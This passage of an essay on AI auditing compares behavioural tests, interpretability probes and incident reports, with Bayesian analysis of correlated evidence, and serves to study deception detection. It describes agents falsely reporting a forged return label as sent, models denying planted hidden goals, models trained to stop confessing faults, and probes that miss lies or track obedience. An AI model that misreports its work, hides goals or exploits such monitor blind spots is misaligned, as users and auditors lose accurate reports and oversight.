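# Combining behavioural tests, interpretability probes and incident reports in AI audits: when a second source of evidence helps

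## What AI audits observe and why auditors combine sources

An AI audit is a structured attempt to find out whether a claim about an AI system is true. The claim, for example "This model does not deceive its users", may come from the company that built the system, a regulator or a published standard. The auditor gathers evidence and reports whether it supports the claim, refutes it or leaves the matter open.

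*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based examination that typically measures a system against rules set beforehand. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want outside auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify leading AI companies' safety and security claims and to evaluate their systems and practices against standards. A lot of current work falls short of these descriptions. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviews audits that examine whole AI systems. Over half of the documents it covers do not specify an explicit role for the auditor, and it concludes that such audits still look more like evaluations than formal audits.

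In any audit, formal or informal, auditors have to use indirect evidence to infer whether a model deceives people, because nobody can open the model and look it up. A channel is one source of evidence about an AI system, with its own way of producing readings. A reading is what the channel produces on one occasion, such as a score, a flag or a written finding. The three kinds of channel that matter most here are behavioural tests, interpretability probes and incident reports.

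Any channel can err in two ways, and each has its own rate:

- The miss rate is the share of real faults that the channel fails to flag.
- The false alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases that the channel flags anyway.

The miss rate and the false alarm rate are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose a model completes 1,000 tasks and deceives the user in 50 of them. A channel that flags 30 of the deceptive runs and 19 of the honest ones has a miss rate of 40% (20 of 50) and a false alarm rate of 2% (19 of 950). Even with that low false alarm rate, 19 of its 49 flags are wrong.

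### Behavioural tests

A behavioural test gives a system inputs and judges what the system does. For the claim about deceiving users, *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated everyday software for email, shopping, payments and calendars. An agent (a language model that can operate these programs) is given a task for a user and meets pressure to misreport, such as a notice threatening its future eligibility or a corrupt file that it needs. The test has 477 such variants, made from 257 tasks, and each variant has a matching version without the pressure. Another language model compares what the agent told the user with the log of what the agent saw and did. A run counts as deceptive if the agent's report materially misleads the user about the task, the actions or the outcome, whether by a false statement, an omission or evasive wording.

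The measured rate across nine models ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each rate is a share of the runs on which the judge reached a decisive verdict, which for GPT-6 Astra were 405 of 477. The judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was also one of the nine models tested.

In one task, the user wants to return a cabinet and have the email with the return label forwarded to a friend, but the attachment is unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another created a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The agent that forged the file scored higher for task completion, so a test that treated failure as a sign of dishonesty would wrongly flag the honest agent and pass the dishonest one. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by requiring a conflict between the agent's report and the log. They also account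 for when the agent learned of a problem. An error message from code that the agent ran at one turn counts as known only from the next turn on.

When behavioural tests miss a fault, it is typically because the tester never tried the conditions that trigger it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have planted faults, which are flaws added deliberately to score auditing methods. They then ran an automated investigator 16 times on each model. Using only ordinary chat, with ten guesses per run, the investigator named the fault in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found faults that show up in ordinary conversation, such as flattery. It rarely found the fault in a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic. That model behaves normally with everyone else, so a tester who never poses as an Anthropic researcher won't see the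 fault.

### Interpretability probes

A probe reads the inside of a model instead of its output. A language model is a neural network, made up of many simple numerical operations arranged in layers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. The model computes these whenever it runs, so reading them takes very little extra computation.

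The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. In the version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, the probe multiplies each number in a token's list by a weight, adds up the results and averages over all the tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b$$

Here $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$, $w$ is the list of weights, $n$ is the number of tokens and $b$ is a constant. The probe converts $s$ into a score between 0 and 1 and raises a flag if the score exceeds a chosen threshold. Researchers find the weights by training the probe on activations from examples they have already labelled, for instance as honest or deceptive. Training picks out the numerical pattern that best separates the two groups, but that pattern may reflect something other than deception.

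*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of what a probe can offer an auditor. Its experiment uses two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal. Only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a reader has no basis for telling the lies from the honest denials. The paper's probe, which is larger and more flexible than a linear probe, flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

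The threshold sets the balance between misses and false alarms. Zhang and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recognise false statements in their agents' runs. At a 2% false alarm rate, the probe caught 21 of 37 falsifying runs, a miss rate of 43%. At 1%, it caught 7, and the miss rate rose to 81%. These figures make the probe look somewhat better than it is, because catches are counted per run and false alarms per turn. Runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If every turn carried an independent 2% risk of a false alarm, the probe would flag about 28% of honest runs at least once (fewer if the false alarms cluster in the same runs). The activations also came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read transcripts that Gemini agents had produced.

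A typical miss occurs when the part of the model that holds the fault is inactive. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when its standing instructions say the customer is an enterprise. When asked, the model tells every user that it has no hidden goal. The probe caught 94% of these denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users, at the same 2% false alarm rate. The researchers suggest that the model, in its free-user persona, may in some sense not believe that it has the goal. If so, the low detection rate would not be a flaw in the probe, but the probe would still not help an auditor who happened to run it in that mode and had to rule on the claim "this model has no hidden goal".

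Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a false alarm in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They cast a model as a spokesperson for Boeing and asked it whether the company had known of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but a standard deception probe flagged the answer. They guess that the probe reacts when a model departs from what its role calls for, and this role called for a lie. The same probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

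### Incident reports

An incident report is a written record of harmful or unintended conduct that someone noticed. It covers whatever happened to occur in ordinary use or in a test that got out of control. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, cite an August 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute on a security incident of its own, which they interpret as a case of a model manipulating real people to advance its objectives. Such reports appeal to auditors because no one has to argue that the conduct could occur outside a contrived scenario. Brundage and colleagues propose that a serious incident should trigger a new review of auditors' earlier conclusions.

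The incidents that reports miss are typically those nobody notices, and deception is unusually likely to produce them. The user with the cabinet reads that the label is on its way and has no reason to complain. Zhang and colleagues point out that users often see only the agent's account of its actions, not the actions themselves.

False alarms tend to arise when someone reads intent into a mistake. For example, a customer whose refund never arrives may report that the agent lied. The agent may have lied, or the shop's software may have returned corrupted data that the agent accurately repeated, and the customer cannot tell which happened without the log. The rates of false alarms and missed incidents are both hard to estimate, because nobody counts the incidents that went unnoticed or the uses in which nothing went wrong.

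### The argument for pairing unlike channels

Each source of evidence has blind spots that another might cover. A probe can distinguish between two denials that read the same, a test can check an agent's report against a log that the user never sees, and an incident report can reveal conduct that no tester thought to look for. Few people dispute that auditors should combine sources, but it is harder to decide which ones to combine with limited time, money and access.

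Research on human-computer interaction seems to supply a rule. Designers of interfaces distinguish redundant channels, which carry the same information about the question asked, from complementary channels, which each supply information that the others lack. Many readers take the lesson to be that combination works best without duplication. Carried over to audits, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Combining channels helps when they do not duplicate each other's information, and duplication adds nothing.
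2. Audit channels are readings of one fixed state of affairs.
3. The thing observed does not influence the readings.

*Conclusion:* auditors should pair the channels that duplicate each other least.

Premise 1 is the rule, and it contains two claims, one about channels that differ and one about channels that repeat. Probability theory is relevant to both because it can be used to calculate exactly how much a second reading should change the view of an auditor who already has the first. Experiments with planted faults are relevant too, because the researchers know the right answer and can compare a pair of channels with either one alone. Practitioners do repeat readings. Zhang and colleagues ask the same judge for three verdicts on every run, which makes little sense if duplication adds nothing.

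Premise 2 is needed because two readings can duplicate each other only if they concern the same thing. The evidence for it comes from studies of what each channel responds to. Von Klinski and colleagues tested lie-detecting probes on sums where the true answer breaks a formatting instruction and a false answer obeys it. Nearly all the earlier probes they tried rated the false answers as more truthful, which suggests that the probes had learned to track obedience. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) identifies the training examples as one source of this problem. If the model always gives the answer that its instructions prescribe, the labels cannot distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for the prescribed answer. Two probes that were both perfect on new examples of that kind scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same set of further trials, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

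Disagreements between sources of evidence also bear on premise 2. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tested Saul-7B, a language model for legal work, for racial bias by having it convict or acquit imaginary defendants. When the defendant's dialect varied, conviction rates for Black and white speakers differed by around 2.5%. Altering the model's internal representation of race instead produced an effect of about 20%. When the prompt stated the defendant's race outright, the behavioural result changed direction, and the model convicted Black defendants less often by almost 15 points. Some of these results may be errors, or they may be accurate measurements of different things.

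Premise 3 lets an auditor use a channel's past error rates as a guide to the next case. A reading that changes while the underlying fault stays the same would be evidence against it. This could happen when a model recognises that it is being tested, which may change its conduct. Training can have a similar effect. In a study by Sheshadri and colleagues, models often confessed their planted faults when asked directly. After the researchers trained them not to confess, the models usually answered the same question about the same fault differently. The company under audit can also shape what auditors see through the information and access it grants. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance, and only at the highest, which they consider not yet feasible, could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

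## Redundant and complementary channels in human-computer interaction

Premise 1, the rule against duplication, draws on research into multimodal interfaces, which let a person use a computer through more than one mode, such as speech, typing, a mouse or a pen. A mode in an interface is roughly equivalent to a channel in an audit. The findings, which don't all agree, come from separate lines of research on how people phrase commands, how software recovers from recognition errors and how people notice messages while busy with something else.

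### The CARE relations

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Four Easy Pieces for Assessing the Usability of Multimodal Interaction* (Coutaz, Nigay and colleagues, 1995), which defines four relations between modes: complementarity, assignment, redundancy and equivalence (CARE). Each definition starts from the system's current state, $s$, and a goal, the state $s'$ that the user wants to reach. For example, $s$ might be an empty flight-search form and $s'$ the same form with Pittsburgh as the destination.

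In the simplified notation below, $\text{reach}(m)$ means that mode $m$ alone is enough to get from $s$ to $s'$. $\text{reach}(M)$ means that a set $M$ of two or more modes is enough when the user combines them all. The user acts within a limited time window $w$.

| Relation | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Any one of the modes is enough, so the user has a choice | $\text{reach}(m)$ for every $m$ in $M$ |
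| Assignment | The user reaches the goal with one particular mode and no other | $\text{reach}(m)$, and every other mode either fails to reach $s'$ or is one the user never picks |
| Redundancy | Any one of the modes is enough, but the user employs all of them within the window | $\text{reach}(m)$ for every $m$ in $M$, with all of $M$ in use within $w$ |
| Complementarity | The user needs all of the modes, and employs them within the window | $\text{reach}(M)$, but not $\text{reach}(M')$ for any smaller part $M'$ of $M$, with all of $M$ in use within $w$ |

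The paper illustrates redundant and complementary channels with a system for looking up flights. A user who both says and types "Flights to Pittsburgh" is using speech and keyboard redundantly, since either would have been enough. A user who says "flights to this city" while clicking on a city is using speech and mouse in a complementary way, since it takes the speech to request flights and the click to identify the city.

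These labels apply to modes only in relation to a goal and a time window. Speech and mouse are complementary when a user says "this city" and clicks. If the system also had a menu of destinations, speech and mouse would be equivalent for the goal of choosing Pittsburgh. The time window matters because someone who types "Flights to Pittsburgh" an hour after saying it is making a new search. So in CARE's terms, calling tests and probes complementary is incomplete without saying which claim the auditor wants to settle and which readings count as belonging together.

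CARE also doesn't rank the relations, and its definition of complementarity doesn't imply that a complementary pair works better than a redundant one. Martin (1999), in *TYCOON*, explicitly separates the types of cooperation between sources from the goals of cooperation. This rival scheme has six types: equivalence, specialization, transfer, redundancy, complementarity and concurrency. Any of them may serve several goals, such as faster interaction and better mutual understanding, so it takes an experiment to find out whether redundancy makes an interaction faster.

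CARE also makes a simplification that matters a lot for audits. It assumes that a mode either reaches the goal or doesn't, with no allowance for a mode that usually works. Real speech recognisers sometimes mistake "Pittsburgh" for another city, and a user who also types the name gives the system a chance to detect the error.

### How people divide a message between speech and pen

*Ten Myths of Multimodal Interaction* (Oviatt, 1999) provides the best-known evidence that people who combine speech and pen input avoid duplicating content. Oviatt reports that the two carried the same information less than 1% of the time even when people were correcting the system's errors and had most reason to repeat themselves. People typically spoke the subject, verb and object of a command and used the pen for the location.

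In one of Oviatt's examples, a user working by voice asked an interactive map to add a boat dock "on the east, no, west end of Reward Lake". When the same user also had a pen, they drew a rectangle and said "Add dock". Locations are awkward to say but easy to draw, so the user drew the location and spoke the rest. Oviatt reports that disfluent language and task-critical errors fell by 36–50% during multimodal interaction.

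This is good evidence about how people give commands to maps, but the slogan drawn from it is broader. In one study that Oviatt summarises, people used both modes together for only 20% of their commands. The share was 86% when the command required them to specify a location and under 1% for general actions such as printing the map. She advises designers not to expect to rely on duplicated information. That is a prediction about what users will supply, and it leaves open how useful a duplicate would be if they did supply one and the first copy was lost.

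In other settings people often repeat themselves. In *Multimodal redundancy across handwriting and speech during computer mediated human-human interactions*, Kaiser, Barthelmess and colleagues (2007) studied whiteboard presentations, a brainstorming meeting and conversations in which people annotated photographs. Speakers often said aloud what they were writing. The repeated words tended to be specific to the topic, and so were likely to be missing from a speech recogniser's vocabulary. Kaiser and colleagues built a system that uses the repetition to learn these words. Handwriting gives evidence of the spelling and speech gives evidence of the sound, so the system benefits from having both, even though a human listener would find the repetition unnecessary.

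Oviatt herself recommends one kind of duplication. In *Perceptual User Interfaces*, Oviatt and Cohen (2000) write that a system must offer "parallel or duplicate functionality" across speech and pen if users are to get the full benefit in handling errors. Users can then accomplish their goals with either mode, which is equivalence in CARE's terms. This lets them avoid a mode's weaknesses, for instance by writing a foreign surname that a speech recogniser would probably get wrong. *Integration themes in multimodal human-computer interaction* (Oviatt and Olsen, 1994), a study with 44 participants, had found that people write digits more often than text, and proper names more often than other text.

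Equivalence also helps users recover from errors. A user whose spoken command fails can write the same command instead, and this tends to work because the speech and handwriting recognisers confuse different things. Words that sound alike may look quite different on paper, so the second attempt is unlikely to fail in the same way, even though its content is identical.

### How two error-prone recognisers correct each other

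Multimodal systems can also recover from errors without a second attempt by the user. Oviatt calls this mutual disambiguation, and she studied it in QuickSet, a system from the Oregon Graduate Institute that accepts speech and pen marks on a map. Oviatt and Cohen describe how it works:

1. The speech recogniser and the gesture recogniser each produce a list of guesses, with an estimated probability for each guess.
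2. The system compares the times at which the speech and the pen marks began and ended, to decide whether they belong to one command.
3. It tries to combine the guesses on one list with those on the other, and discards any pair that could not form a legal command.
4. If more than one pair survives, it ranks them by a weighted sum of the two probabilities.

In simplified form, if $a$ is a spoken guess, $g$ a gesture guess and $L$ the set of legal pairs, the system picks the pair with the highest score:

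$$\text{score}(a,g) = \lambda\,p(a) + (1-\lambda)\,p(g), \qquad (a,g) \in L$$

The weight $\lambda$ reflects how much to trust speech relative to the pen, and the designers estimate it from labelled examples. They do not treat the final ranking as a joint probability because speech and gesture are highly interdependent. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would misstate how strongly the evidence favours a pair.

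Oviatt (2000), in *Taming Recognition Errors with a Multimodal Interface*, gives an example from a user's log. The user said "zoom out" and drew a checkmark. The gesture recogniser identified the checkmark correctly, but the speech recogniser ranked "zoom out" only fourth among its guesses. The three guesses above it could combine only with a circle or a question mark, and neither was among the gesture recogniser's guesses. The system therefore discarded all three, which moved "zoom out" to first place.

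Combining speech and gesture recognition can produce the right command even when both recognisers' top guesses are wrong. In an example from Oviatt's 1999 article, a user said "pan" and drew an arrow. The speech recogniser ranked "pan" fourth and the gesture recogniser ranked the arrow second, yet the system recovered the right command. It could do so only because it had kept the lower-ranked guesses from both recognisers.

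Oviatt first reported the main test of this in *Mutual disambiguation of recognition errors in a multimodal architecture* (1999). Sixteen people, half native English speakers and half accented speakers with a wide range of first languages, gave about 2,000 commands by voice and pen in simulated flood and fire emergencies. The system interpreted one command in eight correctly only because of mutual disambiguation. The error rate for speech was 41% lower in the combined system than with the speech recogniser alone.

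Mutual disambiguation helped more where speech recognition was worse, correcting 15% of accented speakers' commands and 8.5% of native speakers'. Speech recognition was 9.5 percentage points less accurate for accented speakers, but gesture recognition was slightly better for them, and the two groups' final recognition rates did not differ significantly.

A second study varied the surroundings instead of the speaker. Twenty-two native speakers gave half of their commands in a quiet room and half while walking through a cafeteria. Speech recognition dropped by about 10 points in the cafeteria, but gesture recognition did not drop. The rate of mutual disambiguation rose from 9.5% to 16%. Across both settings, combining speech and gesture cut errors by 19% with a noise-cancelling microphone and by 35% with a built-in one.

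These are probably the strongest results in favour of pairing unlike channels, but the mechanism doesn't fit the rule that the channels should share nothing. The checkmark corrected the speech because it carried information about which words the user could have said. If every word could go with every mark, the system would have no illegal pairs to discard, and the pen could not correct the speech recogniser. In another, plainer example of Oviatt's, a user says "ditches", the recogniser's best guess is "ditch", and several pen marks on the map allow the system to restore the plural. Speech and pen both indicated more than one ditch, and the system needed that duplication to catch the error.

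The commands were therefore complementary in CARE's sense, because neither speech nor pen input could complete them alone, but the two inputs overlapped enough in content that one could be used to check the other. They also tended to fail under different conditions, since cafeteria noise can drown out a spoken word but doesn't affect a pen stroke.

Research on machine lip-reading more clearly separates differences in content from differences in error. A speaker's voice and lips convey largely the same sounds, so the two channels are nearly redundant in content. But background noise affects the microphone and not the camera. Oviatt notes that adding lip movements improves speech recognition in noise, and that the relative benefit grows as the noise gets louder.

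### When a display repeats a message

Much of the case against repetition comes from displays, which send information from the machine to a person. A designer can show a warning, sound it, or do both. Psychologists use the term redundancy gain for any improvement in people's performance when a message arrives through two channels instead of one.

Adding a second channel should speed up responses somewhat by chance alone. Morey, Thomas and McCarley (2018), in *Redundant-target processing is robust against changes to task load*, give the example of a railway crossing with a flashing light and a bell. A driver brakes on noticing either one, so the response time depends on whichever channel happens to be faster on that occasion. Suppose 60% of drivers respond within a second to the light alone, and 60% to the bell alone. If the two work independently and don't slow each other down, 84% of drivers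 will respond within a second when both are on, because only $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ will respond to neither in that time.

People don't always do as well as that, because attending to one signal can slow down the processing of the other. The capacity coefficient measures how close they come:

$$C(t)=\frac{H_{AB}(t)}{H_A(t)+H_B(t)}, \qquad H(t)=-\ln\bigl(1-F(t)\bigr)$$

Here $F(t)$ is the share of responses made by time $t$, and the subscripts mark trials with signal A, signal B or both. In the example, a response rate of 84% gives $C = 1$, the benchmark for two independent channels. If only 70% of drivers responded in time, $C$ would be about 0.66, so the second signal would still help, but by less than the benchmark. At 60%, $C$ would be 0.5 and the second signal would add nothing.

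Morey and colleagues used a closely related measure with 120 students, who looked for the letter T in the upper corners of a screen. In most of the experiments, the students also tracked a moving marker with a joystick. When students could process both corners at once, two targets helped less than the benchmark predicts. The joystick task slowed detection but did not change how efficiently students handled two targets.

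Other experiments found that repetition made people worse at whatever else they were doing. Seagull, Wickens and Loeb (2001), in *When is less more?*, had people monitor six vital signs of a simulated patient while doing a manual tracking task, which stood in for the visual demands of direct patient care. The vital signs came as a visual display, as sounds, or as both. People detected abnormal signs about equally fast with the visual display and with both, and more slowly with sound alone. Tracking suffered least with sound alone and most with both. Seagull and colleagues call this a negative redundancy gain.

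The eye-movement data in Seagull's thesis, *Problems With Auditory Alarms in Anesthesia and Tests of a Proposed Solution* (2001), show that people scanned less with the redundant display than with the visual display alone. The sound apparently took over some of the work of looking, but tracking still got worse. These results count against the explanation that people with both displays tracked badly because they had more to look at.

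In *Effects of Data-Link Modality and Display Redundancy on Pilot Performance*, Helleberg and Wickens (2003) gave fifteen flight instructors in a simulator air traffic control instructions as text, synthesised speech, or both. The instructors had to read each instruction back, carry it out and watch for other aircraft. Text alone gave the most accurate readback and disrupted flying the least. Text with speech was no better than text alone and sometimes worse, partly because the voice interrupted what the pilot was doing. Speech alone disrupted flying and traffic-watching the most, since pilots looked down for longer to take notes. Whether a redundant channel helps therefore depends on which channel the designer starts with, since adding speech to text did not help but adding text to speech might have.

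The broadest evidence comes from *Auditory-Visual Redundancy in Vehicle Control Interruptions* (Wickens, Prinet and colleagues, 2011), a meta-analysis of 29 studies in which another task interrupted people controlling a simulated vehicle. Presenting the interrupting task in both sound and vision helped people notice it and locate things in space, and it made verbal communication more accurate. However, it slowed their verbal responses and did harm when the two visual channels were separated. These results favour redundancy for preventing missed alarms, but not for getting quick spoken replies.

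These problems all arise because the person who receives the second message has limited attention and other work to do, not because the message lacks information. An auditor reading many findings may be in a comparable position, as may an automated auditing agent distracted by extra tools.

Duplicating the person instead of the message can fail because people may put in less effort when someone else is also checking. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* compares people who checked an automated system alone with people who shared the job. Those who shared it and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks and each found 25% fewer failures, so the team's combined result was no better than that of one person working alone. When people sharing the job expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as the solo workers, and the team outperformed one person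 working alone.

### Why engineers pay for duplicate sensors

Engineers who combine readings from cameras, radar and other instruments use a similar vocabulary and have a much higher opinion of repetition. Castanedo (2013), in *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques*, sets out three classes that he credits to Durrant-Whyte:

- **Complementary** sensors observe different parts of a scene, like two cameras with different fields of view. Together they give a more complete picture.
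- **Redundant** sensors, which other engineers call competitive, observe the same target, like two cameras whose views overlap. Together they increase confidence in the reading.
- **Cooperative** sensors provide information that the system combines into something new and typically more complex. Castanedo's example is audio with video. Stereo vision is another, since two flat images together yield a depth that neither contains alone.

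Two cameras in one room can belong to more than one class. They are complementary for the corners that only one of them covers and redundant for the middle of the room, which both cover, so the label again depends on the question. But "complementary" has a narrower meaning here than in CARE. The camera that sees the left half of a room provides usable information about that half by itself. In CARE, the word applies to any set of modes that the user must combine to reach the goal, which would include both the stereo pair and the two half-views. An auditor who reads that complementary channels are best should check which meaning the writer intended. The word could refer to a probe that covers cases that no test covers, or to one whose results can be interpreted only alongside a test.

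*Multimodal Information Fusion for Control of Rehabilitation Robots in Motor Dysfunction* gives two engineering reasons to use redundant sensors. Fusing several copies of the same information reduces the effect of noise, and duplicate sensors allow a robot to keep working when one fails. According to the review, complementary sensors are useful because any one sensor covers only part of the robot's surroundings or its own state. Engineers choose between the two depending on whether they are more worried about unreliable readings or gaps in coverage.

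### What the field can lend to premise 1

The claim that duplication adds nothing is correct under the CARE definitions, which assume that a mode that can reach the goal always does. If speech recognition never failed, typing "Pittsburgh" as well as saying it would be wasted effort. But auditors' channels can fail, and so can the sensors that engineers duplicate. The value of a repeated reading therefore depends on how often both channels are wrong together, which has to be worked out with probability theory rather than a taxonomy.

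The other half of the premise, that combining channels helps when they don't duplicate each other, is better supported, but the evidence has a large gap. Oviatt's experiments compared speech and pen with speech alone. They did not compare a complementary pair with a redundant pair on the same task, which an auditor would need in order to prefer one to the other. The experiments do support the narrower claim that a second channel can correct the first if it bears on the same question and tends to fail on different occasions. An auditor who chose channels with as little overlap in content as possible could end up with two that can't correct each other's errors.

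The display studies add a condition about how much attention redundancy demands, and it won't apply equally to every audit. When Zhang and colleagues take three verdicts from the same AI judge, software can tally them, so the repetition takes computing time but no human attention. Someone who has to read and reconcile three long written findings is closer to the position of the pilot, who has text on the screen and a voice reading it out.

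## What a repeated reading of the same fact adds

Two audit channels can give the same information and still have little shared error, meaning they are seldom wrong on the same cases. Suppose a lawyer and an AI judge both check whether an agent's report misled its user. If the lawyer makes mistakes because of tiredness and the AI makes them by misreading long tables, each is a useful check on the other.

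### Two alarms on one question

Suppose 5% of the models an auditor examines have a certain fault, and the auditor's channel flags 80% of the models with the fault and 10% of those without it. Out of 1,000 models, 50 have the fault. The channel flags 40 of those and 95 of the other 950, so 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, have the fault.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in a form that extends easily to more readings:

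$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid\text{reading})}{P(\text{no fault}\mid\text{reading})}=\frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{no fault})}\times\frac{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{fault})}{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{no fault})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for an alarm. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 19, and an alarm raises them to 8 to 19, a probability of about 30%.

Suppose a second channel has the same two rates and is independent of the first given the truth, meaning that once we know whether the model has the fault, one channel's reading does not help predict the other's. The likelihood ratios then multiply, and two alarms raise the odds to 64 to 19, or a probability of about 77%. If the second channel is instead an exact copy of the first, its alarm was certain to follow whether or not the fault was there, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays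 at 30%.

A channel that does not flag the model also provides evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If one independent channel flags the model and the other does not, the probability of a fault is about 9%, not far above the starting probability.

An auditor who doesn't want to calculate probabilities can use a simple rule. With independent channels, the rules perform as follows:

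| Rule | Faults caught | False alarm rate | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one channel | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Flag if either channel flags | 96% | 19% | 21% |
| Flag if both channels flag | 64% | 1% | 77% |

The "either" rule misses a fault only when both channels miss it, which happens for 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2), but it raises a false alarm whenever either channel does. It suits a first screening, where someone will recheck whatever it flags. The "both" rule suits a finding that an auditor intends to publish. If the second channel were an exact copy of the first, all three rows of the table would be identical.

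### When the errors partly overlap

Most pairs of channels fall somewhere between exact copies and full independence. One way to describe the overlap is the correlation $r$ between their errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If $r$ is the same for misses and false alarms, the probability that both channels flag a model is $0.64+0.16r$ when the model is faulty and $0.01+0.09r$ when it is sound.

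Even a small correlation between the channels makes two alarms considerably weaker evidence of a fault. The probability of a fault after two alarms is 77% if the channels are independent, 65% at $r=0.1$ and 45% at $r=0.4$. Most of this drop comes from false alarms. Independent channels both flag a sound model only 1% of the time, and a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles that rate but hardly changes how often both catch a real fault.

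The effect of a second alarm also depends on which errors the channels share. If the two channels have all their false alarms in common but miss faults independently, two alarms put the probability of a fault at 25%, which is lower than after one alarm, because a false first alarm is always followed by a second, whereas a correct one is followed by a second only 80% of the time. If the channels instead share all their misses but raise false alarms independently, two alarms put the probability at 81%, slightly higher than with full independence. However, the second channel then catches no faults that the first one missed. An auditor therefore needs to know about shared misses and shared false alarms separately, since a single correlation figure can hide the difference.

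### Why agreement is a poor sign of duplication

How often two channels agree doesn't show whether they duplicate each other, because channels also agree when both are right. In the example with independent channels, the second channel flags 13.5% of all models but 31% of the models that the first one flagged. Their errors are independent, so the higher rate comes from both channels responding to the same faults, and more accurate channels would agree more often.

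Durrant-Whyte's *Multi Sensor Data Fusion* (2001) explains that two sensor readings of one target can't be independent outright, since both depend on the target. If they were unrelated, there would be little point in combining them. Engineers usually assume that the sensors have nothing in common except the state of the world, so the readings become independent once that state is known.

Researchers who compare AI models correct for accuracy in a similar way. Two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. For two models that are right half the time, the figure is 50%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe an existing measure, error consistency, that removes this expected agreement:

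$$k=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

If two 90%-accurate models agree on 82% of questions, $k$ is 0. If they agree on 91%, $k$ is 0.5, halfway between independent errors and identical ones.

Uncorrelated errors alone don't make a second channel useful. A coin toss has errors uncorrelated with any other channel's, but it flags half of the faulty models and half of the sound ones, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If an auditor flags a model only when both the real channel and the coin flag it, the share of faults caught falls from 80% to 40% and the false alarm rate falls from 10% to 5%. The flags are still right 30% of the time, because the coin removes half of them at random.

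Channels that work in different ways may also share errors. *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, a paper in the philosophy of science, distinguishes lines of evidence that rest on different materials, assumptions or theories from lines that are probabilistically independent. It argues that the first kind of independence, as people usually understand it, is not enough to justify extra confidence when the lines agree. For instance, an interpretability probe and an AI judge differ in nearly every respect, but if researchers trained the probe on the judge's labels, it may well repeat the judge's mistakes.

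### When the same sensor is the better second choice

Even when errors are independent, whether to repeat a reading or switch channels depends on the question. In one of Durrant-Whyte's examples, there is a type 1 target, a type 2 target or no target, each equally likely at the start. Sensor A detects targets well but cannot distinguish the types, while sensor B distinguishes the types but detects targets poorly. Sensor A reports a type 1 target, which raises the probability that a target is present to 90%.

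| Second reading | Some target is present | Target is type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor A again reports type 1 | 98% | 49% |
| Sensor B reports type 1 | 85% | 69% |

After a first reading from sensor A, a second reading from A is more useful for finding out whether a target is present, while a reading from B is more useful for finding out the type of a target already believed to be there. The example assumes that A's two readings err independently, so the second is a new measurement. Under that assumption, the rule that auditors should pair the channels that duplicate each other least leads to the wrong choice of sensor when the question is whether a target is present.

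### The effective number of votes

When there are many channels, a common summary is the number of independent channels that would be worth as much as the group. For $n$ channels whose errors have a mean correlation of $r$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

The formula comes from survey statistics. If $n$ readings each have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, their average has variance $\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)r)/n$. This is the same variance as the average of $n_{\text{eff}} = n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent readings. $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $n$ when $r=0$ and 1 when $r=1$. For any positive $r$, it never exceeds $1/r$, however many channels the auditor adds. At a correlation of 0.4, a thousand channels are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

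The effective number helps an auditor decide whether to add another channel of the same kind, but it doesn't measure how good the channels are. Nine coin tosses have an effective number of nine, even though they carry no information about the system being audited. The effective number also describes an average that weights every channel equally. If a panel has eight exact copies of one judge and a ninth judge whose errors are independent of theirs, the mean correlation is 0.78 and the formula gives 1.25 effective votes, although the panel contains two separate opinions. An auditor who noticed the copies could count them once and get the full value of both opinions.

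The effective number also cannot replace the number of alarms in Bayes' theorem. Two channels with an error correlation of 0.4 have an effective number of 1.43. Multiplying the odds by $8^{1.43}$ would give a probability of about 51% after two alarms, but the correct figure in the earlier example was 45%.

### Panels of AI judges

The best measurements of shared error come from studies of AI judges, because researchers can easily give many of them the same thousands of questions. The usual argument for using a panel of judges goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and they err independently, the majority becomes more accurate as the jury grows.

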